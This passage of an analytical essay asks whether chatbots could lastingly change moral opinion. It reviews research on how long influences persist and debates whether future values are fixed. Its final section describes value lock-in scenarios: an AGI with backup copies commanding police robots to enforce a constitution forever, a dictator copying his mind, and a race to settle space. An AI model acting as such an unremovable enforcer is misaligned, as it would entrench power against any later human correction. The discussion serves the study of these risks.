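Gauthier and colleagues tested switching the algorithm on and switching it off in different groups of people. Switching it on had an effect among the 24 per cent of users who had previously chosen the chronological feed, while switching it off had no effect among the 76 per cent who had used the default. These groups could differ in how easily a feed influences them. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they accept that differences in personality could still matter. Seven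 weeks may also be too short for opinions to revert. The unequal effects are well supported for this platform in 2023, but the claim that the influence persists is therefore partly an inference, and the study can't show how quickly the influence would fade.

A chatbot could have lasting effects in the same way. Someone who becomes concerned about fish after a conversation might subscribe to an animal charity's newsletter. The effect of the conversation might fade within months, but the newsletter would keep coming.

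Laws can preserve a decision for a whole society. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that US states had put to close referendums since 1900. Chance largely decides very close votes, so the policies that narrowly passed should otherwise resemble those that narrowly failed. Passing raised the probability that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. This figure accounts for policies that failed and were adopted later, so it measures contingency as well as persistence. If the effect starts at 100 points and fades steadily, its half-life is at least 75 years.

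The effect was weaker for some policies. Freitas-Groff estimated that after 100 years it was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 per cent support, because these would be more likely to pass eventually. Policies that directly affected more people or had received more news coverage were also less persistent. Laws on prominent moral questions may therefore persist less than the average policy. The national prohibition of alcohol in the United States is an extreme example, since it lasted less than 14 years despite being part of the Constitution.

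A law can survive after the opinion behind it has changed, perhaps because nobody tries to repeal it. Freitas-Groff's result therefore shows that a view may need to prevail only until the vote to have effects that last much longer, but it is not evidence that moral views themselves last for a century.

Elections can have a similar effect. *Long-term consequences of election results*, which also uses close votes, found that a party that narrowly wins a seat in Congress or a state legislature is more likely than not to hold it a decade later. This was still true after three decades in the US Senate and the lower chambers of state legislatures. Electing a Republican instead of a Democrat raised the probability of a conservative vote in the legislature by about 40 percentage points.

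### Claims about centuries

Some researchers report effects that have lasted much longer. In a 2011 study, Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon combined records of the Atlantic and Indian Ocean slave trades with recent surveys of Africans. More than a century after the trades ended, people from ethnic groups that lost more members to slave traders trusted relatives, neighbours and local government less. During the trades, people had sometimes sold neighbours and even relatives into slavery, so parents had good reason to teach their children distrust. Nunn and Wantchekon conclude that most of the effect comes from such inherited beliefs, and less from weak institutions.

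Voigtländer and Voth found an even longer effect in Germany, which they describe in *Hatred transformed*. Towns where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death, around 1350, were still more antisemitic than other towns in the 1920s and 1930s, nearly 600 years later, despite the Reformation, the Thirty Years' War and industrialisation.

These studies compare places, and neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. In Italy, for example, many things vary gradually from north to south, so any two of them will look related whether or not one affects the other. The similarity between neighbours also means that a hundred towns provide much less information than a hundred unrelated observations, and a researcher who ignores this will be far too confident in the result.

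Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, tested how serious the problem was in 27 published studies. He replaced the historical cause with spatial noise, meaning random numbers generated so that nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the historical cause did. When he replaced the modern outcome with noise instead, the historical cause could still appear to explain it.

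Conley and Kelly (2024) show how this happens in a later paper, also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, using 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town two unrelated values, both of which varied gradually across the map, and tested for a link. The usual measure is the t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, an estimate of how much the effect could vary by chance. When observations are independent, unrelated variables produce a t-statistic above 2 in about 5 per cent of tests. In this simulation, the t-statistic was above 2 in 38 per cent of tests and above 4, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence, in 8 per cent.

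They then retested 30 well-known persistence studies. Adding simple controls for geography, such as latitude and longitude, made about a third of the results statistically insignificant. When they used more flexible controls and also corrected for similarity between neighbours, only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5 per cent level. When they divided the map into a few large regions, the effect was reversed in at least one region in two thirds of the studies. *Spatial unit roots and spurious regression* (2024) reports a similar problem and adds that standard corrections may fail when neighbours are very similar.

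Conley and Kelly themselves give two of the best replies. They say that a result can be insignificant because the data are too weak to detect a real effect, and that other evidence in each study may be more robust than the one leading calculation they retested. Nunn and Wantchekon, for instance, also examined people who lived outside their ethnic group's homeland, to separate inherited beliefs from the effects of local institutions. The results on African mistrust and medieval pogroms both remained significant after the simple controls for geography. This isn't very reassuring, because most of the 30 did too, and nearly all of them became insignificant under the stricter test.

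A third reply is that the criticism applies only to comparisons between places. Voigtländer and Voth's main result on Nazi schooling compares people born in different decades, the study of X randomly assigned people to feeds, and Freitas-Groff compares narrow wins with narrow losses. The evidence for effects lasting decades is therefore much stronger than for effects lasting centuries. However, Voigtländer and Voth also claim that indoctrination worked best in towns with a history of antisemitism, and this claim is more vulnerable to the criticism because it does compare places.

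### Influences that left no trace

Historians and economists usually study an influence because they suspect it had a lasting effect. Few would collect data on a forgotten preacher or a failed temperance campaign to show that it has no effect today, and journals might not publish the result if they did. Published cases are therefore a biased sample. If a thousand movements have tried to change moral opinion and twenty had effects that lasted a century, a reader of the literature could learn about only those twenty and conclude that moral change usually lasts.

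This bias also makes the statistical problem worse. Conley and Kelly note that defenders of persistence studies could once dismiss complaints about selective publication, because selection alone seemed unable to produce t-statistics of 4 or 5. But in their simulation, about one in twelve pairs of unrelated variables produced a t-statistic above 4. A researcher who tried a dozen historical causes could expect to find one with a link to the present that looked very strong but was meaningless.

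Freitas-Groff's data are less affected by this bias, because he collected close referendums without first checking whether the policies had survived. The results of the chatbot experiments also include effects that disappeared, such as the increase in donations. To estimate without bias how long moral change lasts, researchers would need a similar list of movements and campaigns, chosen before anyone looked at their results. Without one, the long half-lives from history are better evidence that moral change can last than that it normally does.

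### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

People can bring about a change that lasts for centuries and still have little long-term effect, if the change would have happened without them. The abolition of slavery is the main historical case in debates about this. Abolition has clearly lasted: slavery was legal in much of the world in 1750, and no country officially permits it now, although forced labour continues illegally. If abolition was inevitable, its campaigners only made it happen sooner, as Edison did with electric light.

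The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the British campaign against the slave trade could easily not have happened. By the mid-eighteenth century, many Britons already thought slavery was wrong, but they did almost nothing about it. In Brown's account, the American War of Independence changed this. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about slavery, and losing the war left many Britons worried about the moral standing of their empire. Opposing the slave trade became a way to demonstrate virtue. In the 1780s, small groups of Quakers and evangelical Christians, who had their own religious reasons for taking up the cause, turned this mood into an organised campaign. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and passed a law ending slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

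MacAskill draws on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He emphasises the Quakers of colonial Pennsylvania, including Benjamin Lay, who spent decades publicly shaming fellow Quakers for owning slaves. In 1776 the Philadelphia Quakers barred their members from slaveholding. MacAskill takes seriously the possibility that slavery could still be widespread in a world with modern technology if events had gone differently.

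The best-known rival explanation is economic. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the Caribbean sugar colonies were in decline after American independence, and that Britain's new industrial economy no longer needed them. On this view, Parliament abolished slavery once it was no longer profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave economy was still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. Abolition also cost the government £20 million in compensation to slave owners after 1833, about 40 per cent of its annual spending at the time.

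Drescher's evidence seriously weakens the claim that slavery had become unprofitable, but other structural explanations don't depend on that claim. Industrialisation gave money and political influence to people who had no stake in slavery, even while slavery remained profitable for planters. The historian Thomas Haskell suggested that taking part in a market economy led people to think about the distant consequences of their actions, and so to feel responsible for strangers. Enslaved people also resisted, most successfully in the revolution that began in 1791 in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Their resistance made slavery more dangerous to maintain and did not depend on British campaigners.

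Comparisons between countries give both sides some support. Like Britain, the Netherlands was rich, commercial and largely Protestant, but it never had a mass movement against slavery as large as Britain's, and it kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. France abolished slavery in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France did not abolish it for good until 1848. These differences suggest that economic development did not determine when abolition came, but all three countries did eventually abolish slavery, as a structural explanation would predict.

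The agreement between countries on abolition is weaker evidence than it looks, because they influenced each other. Britain used its navy and treaties to suppress other nations' slave trades, so many later abolitions may have depended partly on the British one. If so, the abolitions are closer to a single case than to dozens of independent ones. Industrial technology is also compatible with forced labour, which Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used on a vast scale.

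Campaigners very probably affected when slavery ended. Whether it would have ended without them is much less certain, and the value of their long-run influence depends mainly on that question. In Brown's account, widespread disapproval of slavery achieved little for decades, until people organised. A chatbot that made millions of people slightly more concerned about fish might likewise achieve little unless a campaign made use of their concern.

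### From months to centuries

The table gives rough half-lives for the cases above, calculated as if each change faded at a steady rate. The chatbot and East German evidence contradicts that assumption, so the half-lives are useful only for comparing orders of magnitude.

| Influence | Time since it ended | What remained | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot conversation about a policy | Typically 10 months | 14% of the first effect | About 3.5 months |
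| Communism in East Germany (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, and the 2017 survey) | 7 to 27 years | A 9.8-point gap on support for the sick in 2017 | About 10 years at first, later about 70 |
| Nazi schooling (Voigtländer and Voth) | 51 to 61 years | 5.8 points more committed antisemites | 18 to 27 years, if the original effect was 50 or 25 points |
| A narrow win in a state referendum (Freitas-Groff) | Up to 100 years | More than 40 points | 75 years or more, for the policy |
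| The slave trades and medieval pogroms | More than a century, and nearly 600 years | Less trust, and more antisemitism | Centuries, if the effects are real |

The feed algorithm is missing because nobody measured how its effect faded.

The influences with long half-lives were unlike a chatbot conversation. Nazi schools taught children for years, at an age when they had few settled opinions, and the regime suppressed dissent. Most chatbot experiments lasted minutes and involved adults, who then went back to hearing other views. An AI tutor that taught a child every day for ten years would be more like a school, although it would still compete with parents, teachers and friends.

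Laws and other institutions, by contrast, don't need anyone to remain persuaded in order to last. A referendum result stays in force until someone organises a majority to overturn it, and a legislator who wins narrowly has an incumbent's advantages at the next election. A single conversation doesn't create a law or put anyone in office, so it can affect institutions only through what people do while they still hold the opinion it led them to.

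Parents matter most for effects that outlive the people first influenced. If each generation passes on half of a difference in opinion, and a generation lasts thirty years, only about a tenth of the difference remains after a century. For half of it to remain after 200 years, each generation must pass on about 90 per cent. Parents are unlikely to manage that alone, because children also learn from people outside the family. Such a high rate is more plausible when schools, churches and neighbours all teach the same thing, as they might have done in a small medieval town.

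## The case that future human views are largely fixed

Sceptics expect future moral views to turn out much the same whatever chatbots say. They can argue that economic conditions, competition or good reasoning will largely determine those views, or cite evidence that adults seldom change their views permanently. These four arguments have different premises and leave different amounts of room for chatbots to influence opinion. For example, even if adults never changed their minds, their grandchildren might still believe something different.

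### Adults who return to their old opinions

In 1972, over 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, dropped the question. Either many people had changed their minds, or older generations had died and been replaced by younger ones with different views (cohort replacement).

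Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tried to find out which process is more common. They used 183 questions that the GSS had put to the same people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. If people change their minds for good, their second answer should predict their third better than their first answer does. If people have a settled view and their answers merely wander around it, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. The test uses this equation:

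expected third answer = *a* + *b* × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here *a* is a constant and *b* measures how consistent people's answers are. The important number is φ, which is 0.5 if the two earlier answers are equally informative and 1 if only the more recent one matters.

For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, but it was 0.62 for the question of whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered that question three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of them had lastingly changed their views, about 129 would have given the new answer again at the third interview. In fact, 147 did. The extra 18 people are less than 1 per cent of the sample. There was no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions, and it involved no more than 5 per cent of people on any question.

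The same researchers reached a similar result with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley 2021). They analysed 536 combinations of a question and a group of respondents. Settled views explained the answers better in 71 per cent of the combinations and lasting change did in 16 per cent, while the rest were unclear. The only three questions that showed lasting change in every group were about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar, which are habits and possessions, not moral views.

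These findings fit the chatbot experiments, in which most of a shift in political opinion disappeared within months. The one exception was gay rights, where all six questions showed some lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey attribute this to how much public attention the subject received in those years. Support for legalising marijuana also rose, but mainly because younger cohorts replaced older ones. Adults may therefore be more open to lasting change when an issue is prominent, though only a few issues can be prominent at once.

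The 2020 method can't detect a change that moves everyone in the same direction, because the constant *a* absorbs it. If everybody used the same assistant and it raised everybody's concern for fish by five points, φ would stay the same. The 2021 paper partly fills this gap, because a model with no lasting individual change and no change in the average fitted 83 per cent of the combinations acceptably. But the surveys ended years before ChatGPT existed, so they show only that the influences of that time rarely had lasting effects on adults. They also followed each person for only four years. According to *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), studies that follow people for longer increasingly find changes after major life transitions.

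The main reply to this argument is that AI could still influence people while they are young. On 14 of the 22 questions where Kiley and Vaisey found a consistent difference between age groups, younger people changed more. Lasting change in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative disappeared after the age of 30. Many other views seem to be settled before 18, the youngest age the survey covers. An AI tutor might therefore have far more lasting influence than a chatbot that argues with voters, and its students, once adults, would resist changing the views it had taught them.

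Public opinion would still change slowly. Suppose adult life lasts 60 years, every age is equally common, and AI tutors make each new group of 18-year-olds 10 points more concerned about fish than they would have been. The average among adults then rises by a sixth of a point a year, reaching 1.7 points after ten years and 10 points after sixty. If the tutors lose their influence after ten years, the average stays 1.7 points higher for another fifty. The increase then disappears as those groups die, unless they have passed the view on to their children.

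This argument is mostly about how fast opinions change and whose opinions change. It doesn't limit where opinion ends up, because a society in which nobody over 30 ever changed their mind could still adopt almost any values within a few generations.

### Wealth and ways of life

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economic development leads people to care less about obedience to the group and more about self-expression and individual freedom, because people who are used to being secure can more easily tolerate those who live differently. The historian Ian Morris makes the broader claim that societies come to hold the values that suit the way they obtain energy. If economic life determines values, and most countries eventually become rich, then their values should end up similar, whatever moral views AI systems express in the meantime.

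Surveys provide some support for this case. *Emancipating Sexuality* reports a trend across societies towards "emancipative" values, which put individual freedom above the demands of the group. It uses data from the World Values Survey, which has measured people's values in many countries since 1981.

The best evidence against convergence comes from the same survey. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries grew further apart on 27 of the 40 questions that the survey always asked. The variation between countries rose by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. The share of Australians who chose obedience fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

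Pakistan did not become as rich as Australia, so comparing them does not count against Inglehart's view. Hong Kong and Canada are a fairer test, because income per person in both rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

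Both places nevertheless moved in the same direction. The gap between two societies can widen even as they move towards the same values, if one changes faster. Jackson and Medvedev raise the possibility that some countries have not been rich for long enough for wealth to have changed their values, especially if values change with the generations. They also found that divergence slowed over time, and that throughout the four decades wealth was the best predictor of which countries had similar values. However, location became a much better predictor as neighbouring countries grew more alike. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that wealth soon produces the same values everywhere. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which wealth pushes most societies in one direction but culture and history affect how far they go.

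It is also unclear how far wealth shapes values, rather than the reverse. *Cultures and Persons* describes the political scientist Christian Welzel's analysis of 49 countries, in which wealth predicted a later rise in emancipative values and those values predicted a later rise in wealth. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* sets out a theory that reverses Inglehart's order, in which economies could not develop until reason and humanism had displaced strong religious customs and hostility to outsiders. If values partly determine which societies become rich, changing people's values early could alter the economic conditions that are supposed to determine those values.

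AI might also break the connection between wealth and liberal values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider the possibility that liberal values have spread because they suit a post-industrial economy. They doubt that this would continue after AGI, when human labour may have no economic value. Whether they are right depends on why the connection exists. If it exists because security makes people more tolerant, an AI-driven boom that made everyone secure should continue the trend. But the trend could stop as soon as machines replace human workers if it depends on rulers needing those workers to be educated and willing.

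Material conditions probably leave the least room for influence on broad attitudes such as tolerance and obedience, and much more on specific questions such as how people should treat fish. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that factory farming did not exist in 1900 but was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. Growing wealth has enabled people to eat far more meat but has not yet led most of them to object to how the animals live.

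### Values that outgrow their rivals

Values can also spread without anyone changing their mind. If people with certain values have more children or save more money, in time they will make up more of the population or control more of its wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this asymmetric growth. Their example is altruists, who may save more and have larger families because they care about people in the distant future.

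Simple arithmetic shows why a sceptic might find this argument attractive. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population and grows 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else will be half the population after about 460 years. If a chatbot's conversions doubled the group at the start, it would reach half after about 390 years. The conversions would bring that date forward by about 70 years, but the group would have reached half the population without them.

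A chatbot that permanently changed the rate at which people left the group could make a much larger difference. If an extra 1 per cent of members left each year, the group would lose its growth advantage and never take over. The argument is therefore stronger against a temporary influence than against one that future AI systems continue. It also assumes that children keep their parents' values, but many don't.

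A more general difficulty is that competition often favours a trait that is compatible with many moral views. Patience helps people accumulate wealth, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a patient person may be saving for the good of others, for their own distant future or for a misguided ideology. Competition could ensure that patient people end up in charge without determining their moral views, such as whether they care about fish. Early influence might determine those views.

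Groups also spread their values through force and pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against the practice after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. In this case a stronger group's values prevailed, but that doesn't show that this group had to be the stronger one. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. So even if the winner's values spread, we can't predict which values those will be without knowing who will win.

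Laws and institutions also affect which values succeed. In Ao and Wu's model of moral AI, selfishness spread under one set of rules, but a right to refuse partners could prevent this. This argument has the least direct evidence of the four, because nobody has measured which moral views have a lasting advantage in growth. Any such advantage may also take centuries to have an effect, and AI could make major decisions permanent long before then.

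### Whether reflection would bring people together

Given thousands of years to think about ethics, with accurate information and excellent advice, people might all reach the same conclusions. If so, today's disagreements exist only because people have not thought enough, and any disagreement that chatbots add will eventually disappear too. This argument assumes that people will get the chance to reflect, that they will take it, and that reflection will lead them from different starting points to the same conclusions.

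Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, makes the last of these requirements more plausible. Mathematicians who start with different guesses can come to agree because their questions have right answers, and the same may be true in ethics. Some current disagreement also probably comes from mistakes about facts or logic, which AI should be good at correcting. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, meaning that they can barely do philosophy at all. If he is right, much better thinkers might resolve questions that have divided humans for millennia.

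Other philosophers think that what is right depends on people's own preferences. On a sophisticated version of this view, it depends on what a person would want after an idealised process of reflection, which might involve learning all the facts and removing contradictions from their views. But a person can remove a contradiction in more than one way. Someone who thinks that animal suffering matters and also that fishing is fine could give up either belief. The choice depends on how strongly they feel about each, how much they value simple theories and how far they are willing to move from their present opinions. A single correct procedure for everyone would determine which belief to give up, but it would also bring back the kind of objectivity that this view was meant to avoid.

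MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that convergence is unlikely even under good conditions. They give several reasons not to infer it from the agreement we see today:

- People with different values currently agree on goods such as health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to decide what they ultimately want. A life designed for the greatest pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible.
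- People have strong incentives to conform, since unusual moral views can cost them friends and business.
- Humans have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close. After a hundred miles, even a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart.
- In future, people may alter their own minds and rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities, which gives them many more ways to diverge.

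They don't find past moral progress reassuring either. Liberal values may have spread through historical luck, because they suited industrial economies, or because global trade rewarded conformity. None of these explanations involves people reasoning their way to the same conclusion. Progress has also depended heavily on oppressed groups campaigning for themselves, which chickens and fish cannot do.

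They also doubt that people would want to reflect or would act on their conclusions. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after endless reflection, they would think it wrong to favour their partner over a stranger, but most people would buy the present anyway. If moral realism is true, the correct view might be so strange that people would avoid learning about it or refuse to follow it.

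Some of this is compatible with fixed views. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to know how likely an excellent future is, so they ask whether most people with power would converge on an accurate moral view and be motivated to act on it. Opinion could be fixed even if they would not. Everyone might converge on a false view, or agree about what is right and then ignore it, and a chatbot's influence on their opinions would still disappear.

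Their standard also requires agreement on details. To meet it, two people who both came to believe that only happiness matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Disagreement about these details would matter enormously if they were deciding how to use whole galaxies, but they could still agree that the suffering of fish is bad.

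In online debates about AI alignment, some people expect nearly all humans to reach similar moral views after enough reflection, though they don't expect the same of aliens or AI systems. Humans already share a great deal, including instincts about fairness and affection for their families. Scarcity may have caused much of the cruelty in history, and advanced technology could end it. People would also have good reason to share the future with others who might just as easily have been in control.

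This argument is most persuasive as a prediction of basic decency. People can agree to share the future with everyone else without adopting their values, and the reasons for sharing apply mainly to those who can share in return, which fish can't do. People might therefore converge on how to treat each other but continue to disagree about animals. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that shared human preferences are too vague to select one answer from a vast number of possibilities. Their objection is strongest for detailed questions about what to create.

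How much influence a chatbot could have depends on whether people's starting points affect the views they reach after reflection. If everyone who thinks hard enough reaches the truth, early influence changes only how soon they get there. If the result depends on a person's first intuitions, or on which arguments they are inclined to accept, a chatbot that altered either could change the person's eventual views. If everyone reflected with the help of the same AI adviser, they might all agree because of the adviser. This would look like convergence, but a different adviser might have led them all to another view.

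### What forecasts can and cannot show

Moral opinion sometimes follows a steady trend for decades. Such a trend can make later opinion predictable without showing that it was inevitable. For example, people in Britain will almost certainly still drive on the left in ten years, but they could just as well have ended up driving on the right.

Researchers have begun to test how predictable moral opinion is. In the preprint *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the share of Americans who had told the General Social Survey that same-sex relations are "not wrong at all", which was 11 per cent in 1973, 13 per cent in 1990, 42 per cent in 2010 and 62 per cent in 2021. GPT-4o had to predict the figure for 2024, which it could not have seen because its training data ended in October 2023. It predicted 69 per cent, with a 90 per cent chance that the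 figure would lie between 66 and 72. The actual figure was 55 per cent.

A change in survey method may explain part of the fall, since the GSS moved from in-person interviews to mainly online questionnaires, and people may be more candid online. But according to Ghenis, the figure fell from 61 to 55 per cent between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, which both used mainly online questionnaires. Gallup also recorded a fall in the share of Americans calling same-sex relations morally acceptable, from 71 per cent in 2022 to 64 per cent in 2023. The blog post *Backlash of Homophobia?* expresses doubt that the Gallup result marks a long-term reversal.

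Cohort replacement can't have caused the fall in acceptance in the GSS, because acceptance dropped by 7 to 10 points in every age group within three years. Either many people changed their minds or they temporarily gave different answers in a heated election year. The second explanation is compatible with the settled dispositions that Kiley and Vaisey describe, which allow for temporary swings. The next few surveys should help to show which explanation is right.

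An older model did somewhat better over a longer period. Starting from figures for 2010, GPT-3.5 predicted the answers to 16 questions in 2024 with an average error of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 points for a forecast of no change. The preprint's table shows that the model got the direction of change right for 14 of the 16 questions (the text gives 15), but guessing "more liberal" every time would have been right for 13. The model also missed the size of the largest changes. For example, support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 44 to 60 per cent, but the model predicted 46.

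Ghenis suggests forecasting what people would value under particular conditions, such as general abundance, instead of in a particular year. In 2024, 67 per cent of the richest quarter of Americans accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43 per cent of the poorest quarter. If wealth causes this difference, people should become more accepting as they get richer. But education or city life could also explain the difference, as the preprint acknowledges.

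Even perfect forecasts would not show that views are fixed, because they might succeed only while the causes of change stay steady, and what chatbots tell people could be one of those causes. A failed forecast over three years does not show that views depend on chance events either, since opinion may later return to its earlier course. To tell whether views are fixed or path-dependent, researchers have to compare groups that experienced different influences.

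### Observations that would help to decide

Once groups that start with different opinions face similar conditions, they should end with the same opinions if future views are fixed, and continue to differ if views are path-dependent. Each comparison below tests part of this prediction.

| Comparison | Result that would favour fixed views | Result that would favour path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that have been equally rich for several generations | Those that were slower to change catch up | They settle on different values and stay there |
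| Children who grow up with assistants that express different moral views | They hold similar views by middle age | They still differ, and so do their children |
| Groups with rival values under different laws | The same values spread under every set of laws | The laws determine which values spread |
| Opinion after a sudden change, such as the fall in acceptance of same-sex relations | It returns to its earlier trend | It stays on a new course |
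| People with opposing views who reflect for months, each with a randomly assigned AI adviser | They reach the same conclusions whichever adviser they had | Their conclusions depend on their first views or their adviser |

As with the abolition of slavery, agreement between groups is good evidence for fixed views only if they reached it separately, and a lasting difference is good evidence for path dependence only if the groups faced similar conditions.

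The last two comparisons could produce results within a few years. The experiment with AI advisers would be the more informative of the two, because researchers could choose both the advisers and the starting views. But a few months of reflection is a poor substitute for the centuries the argument concerns, since any agreement or disagreement at the end of the experiment might not have lasted.

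## How a temporary change could become permanent

A temporary shift in moral opinion can affect the distant future if it lasts until something locks in the values people hold at the time. Suppose chatbots cause support for protecting fish by law to rise from 45 to 50 per cent, and the increase would fade by 2100. If a country adopts an unchangeable constitution in 2045, while some of the increase remains, that extra support may decide whether the constitution protects fish. Any such protection would stay in force after the extra support had faded.

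In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may soon cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) counts this pattern of early flexibility and later rigidity among the book's contentious claims. History offers little support for the claim of later rigidity, since almost every ruler who wanted to keep things as they were has failed.

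In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky lists reasons why they failed. Powerful people died, and new generations with other values replaced the old. Governments could not monitor everything in their territory. Bad weather and shortages upset their plans, and other societies attacked them. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could remove most of these causes of change, though he is less sure about attacks from outside. MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes technologies that might remove them. He assumes AGI would greatly speed up research, so that many of these technologies would arrive within years or decades of each other.

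### Values that outlast the people who hold them

The most direct way to make values permanent would be to have an AGI enforce them. Suppose a government wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then make every military and police robot obey the AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident could destroy them all. As the working copies learned from experience, the government could reload the original to check that their goals had not changed. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

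The ghosts would preserve more than the constitution's text. Human judges can decide that a ban on cruelty covers fish once most people think it should. An AGI that kept consulting the ghosts would go on applying the word "cruelty" as the constitution's authors understood it, so opinions that nobody had thought to write down could also survive. Views on subjects outside the constitution could still change as freely as before.

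A single country could use this method at home. Two countries could also use it to enforce a treaty without a world government, if each could inspect the other's AI systems closely enough to know that they would comply.

Very long lives would preserve opinions in another way, by ending cohort replacement. In the earlier example of AI tutors, the effect on public opinion disappeared as the generations the tutors had taught died. If those people never died, the effect could last. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind onto a computer, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

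The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, that immortality does not make values stable. Cities, firms and nations can last for centuries, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep changing it, and it stops working properly as the systems around it change. The surveys that found little lasting change in adults covered only four years, and slow change adds up. If half a per cent of immortal people changed their minds for good each year, only about one in 150 would still hold their original view after a thousand years. Long life alone might turn an effect that lasts decades into one that lasts centuries, but it would not make the effect permanent.

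People could reduce this drift by using technology to alter their own minds. A religious believer might choose to become incapable of doubt, and a party member might prove their loyalty by making it irreversible. MacAskill expects that social pressure could spread the practice beyond extremists, because communities might expect their members to acquire an unshakeable horror of views the community finds repugnant. Some of these changes would also last because the person would no longer want to undo them, as when someone chooses to obey a particular teacher and to want to keep obeying. If a chatbot had changed a person's opinion shortly before they altered their mind in this way, the new opinion could become permanent. But people might also use the same technology to explore new values, which would make opinion less stable.

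A change in values could last across generations if people designed their successors to hold the same values. Most future minds may be AI systems, whose makers will choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences. Parents now pass on only part of a difference in opinion, so the difference shrinks with each generation, but it would not shrink if they could pass on all of it.

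MacAskill points out that a dictator with this technology would not need to spy on anyone, because the citizens would sincerely support the regime. The technology could also stop opinion from changing in a free country. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and people with better ideas take their place. Moral progress may depend on the same process, which would stop if each generation designed the next to share its views.

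### Keeping out rivals and surprises

Even values that are stable within a society can disappear if an enemy conquers it or an invention transforms it. MacAskill expects fewer upheavals from inventions once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover. Better forecasting would help leaders avoid mistakes, and better technology would protect them from disease, floods and drought.

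Concentrated power would remove outside pressure, because if one government ruled the world, no rival could defeat it or show its citizens another way of living. Such a government could preserve values very well, but they might be the values of one dictator, in which case a chatbot that had changed the minds of a hundred million other people would have had no lasting effect. MacAskill adds that people who seize absolute power are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A world government that grew out of elections or treaties would reflect more people's views.

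Values could also survive without a single ruler if defence became much easier than attack. Every group could then keep what it held at the start and its way of life. Past periods of this kind, such as the age of castles, ended when somebody invented a better weapon. MacAskill thinks that settling space could make the advantage of defence permanent, if star systems are very hard to conquer. Settlement might begin soon after AGI. He cites calculations that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies.

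The first division of space would then influence everything afterwards. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the most powerful groups of that time would own nearly all of it, and an auction would favour the richest. A fairer system would give more weight to ordinary opinion. If every adult received an equal share of the stars, the proportion of territory where fish were protected might roughly match the proportion of adults who cared about them.

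But the race itself could change the result. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* warns that a free-for-all might favour "locust" value systems, whose only goal is to acquire and consume resources. It also describes speculative ways one reckless civilisation could destroy all the others within its reach, however well they defended their borders. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* similarly objected that if several immortal powers with conflicting values kept fighting, natural selection would continue among them, and the outcome would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth.

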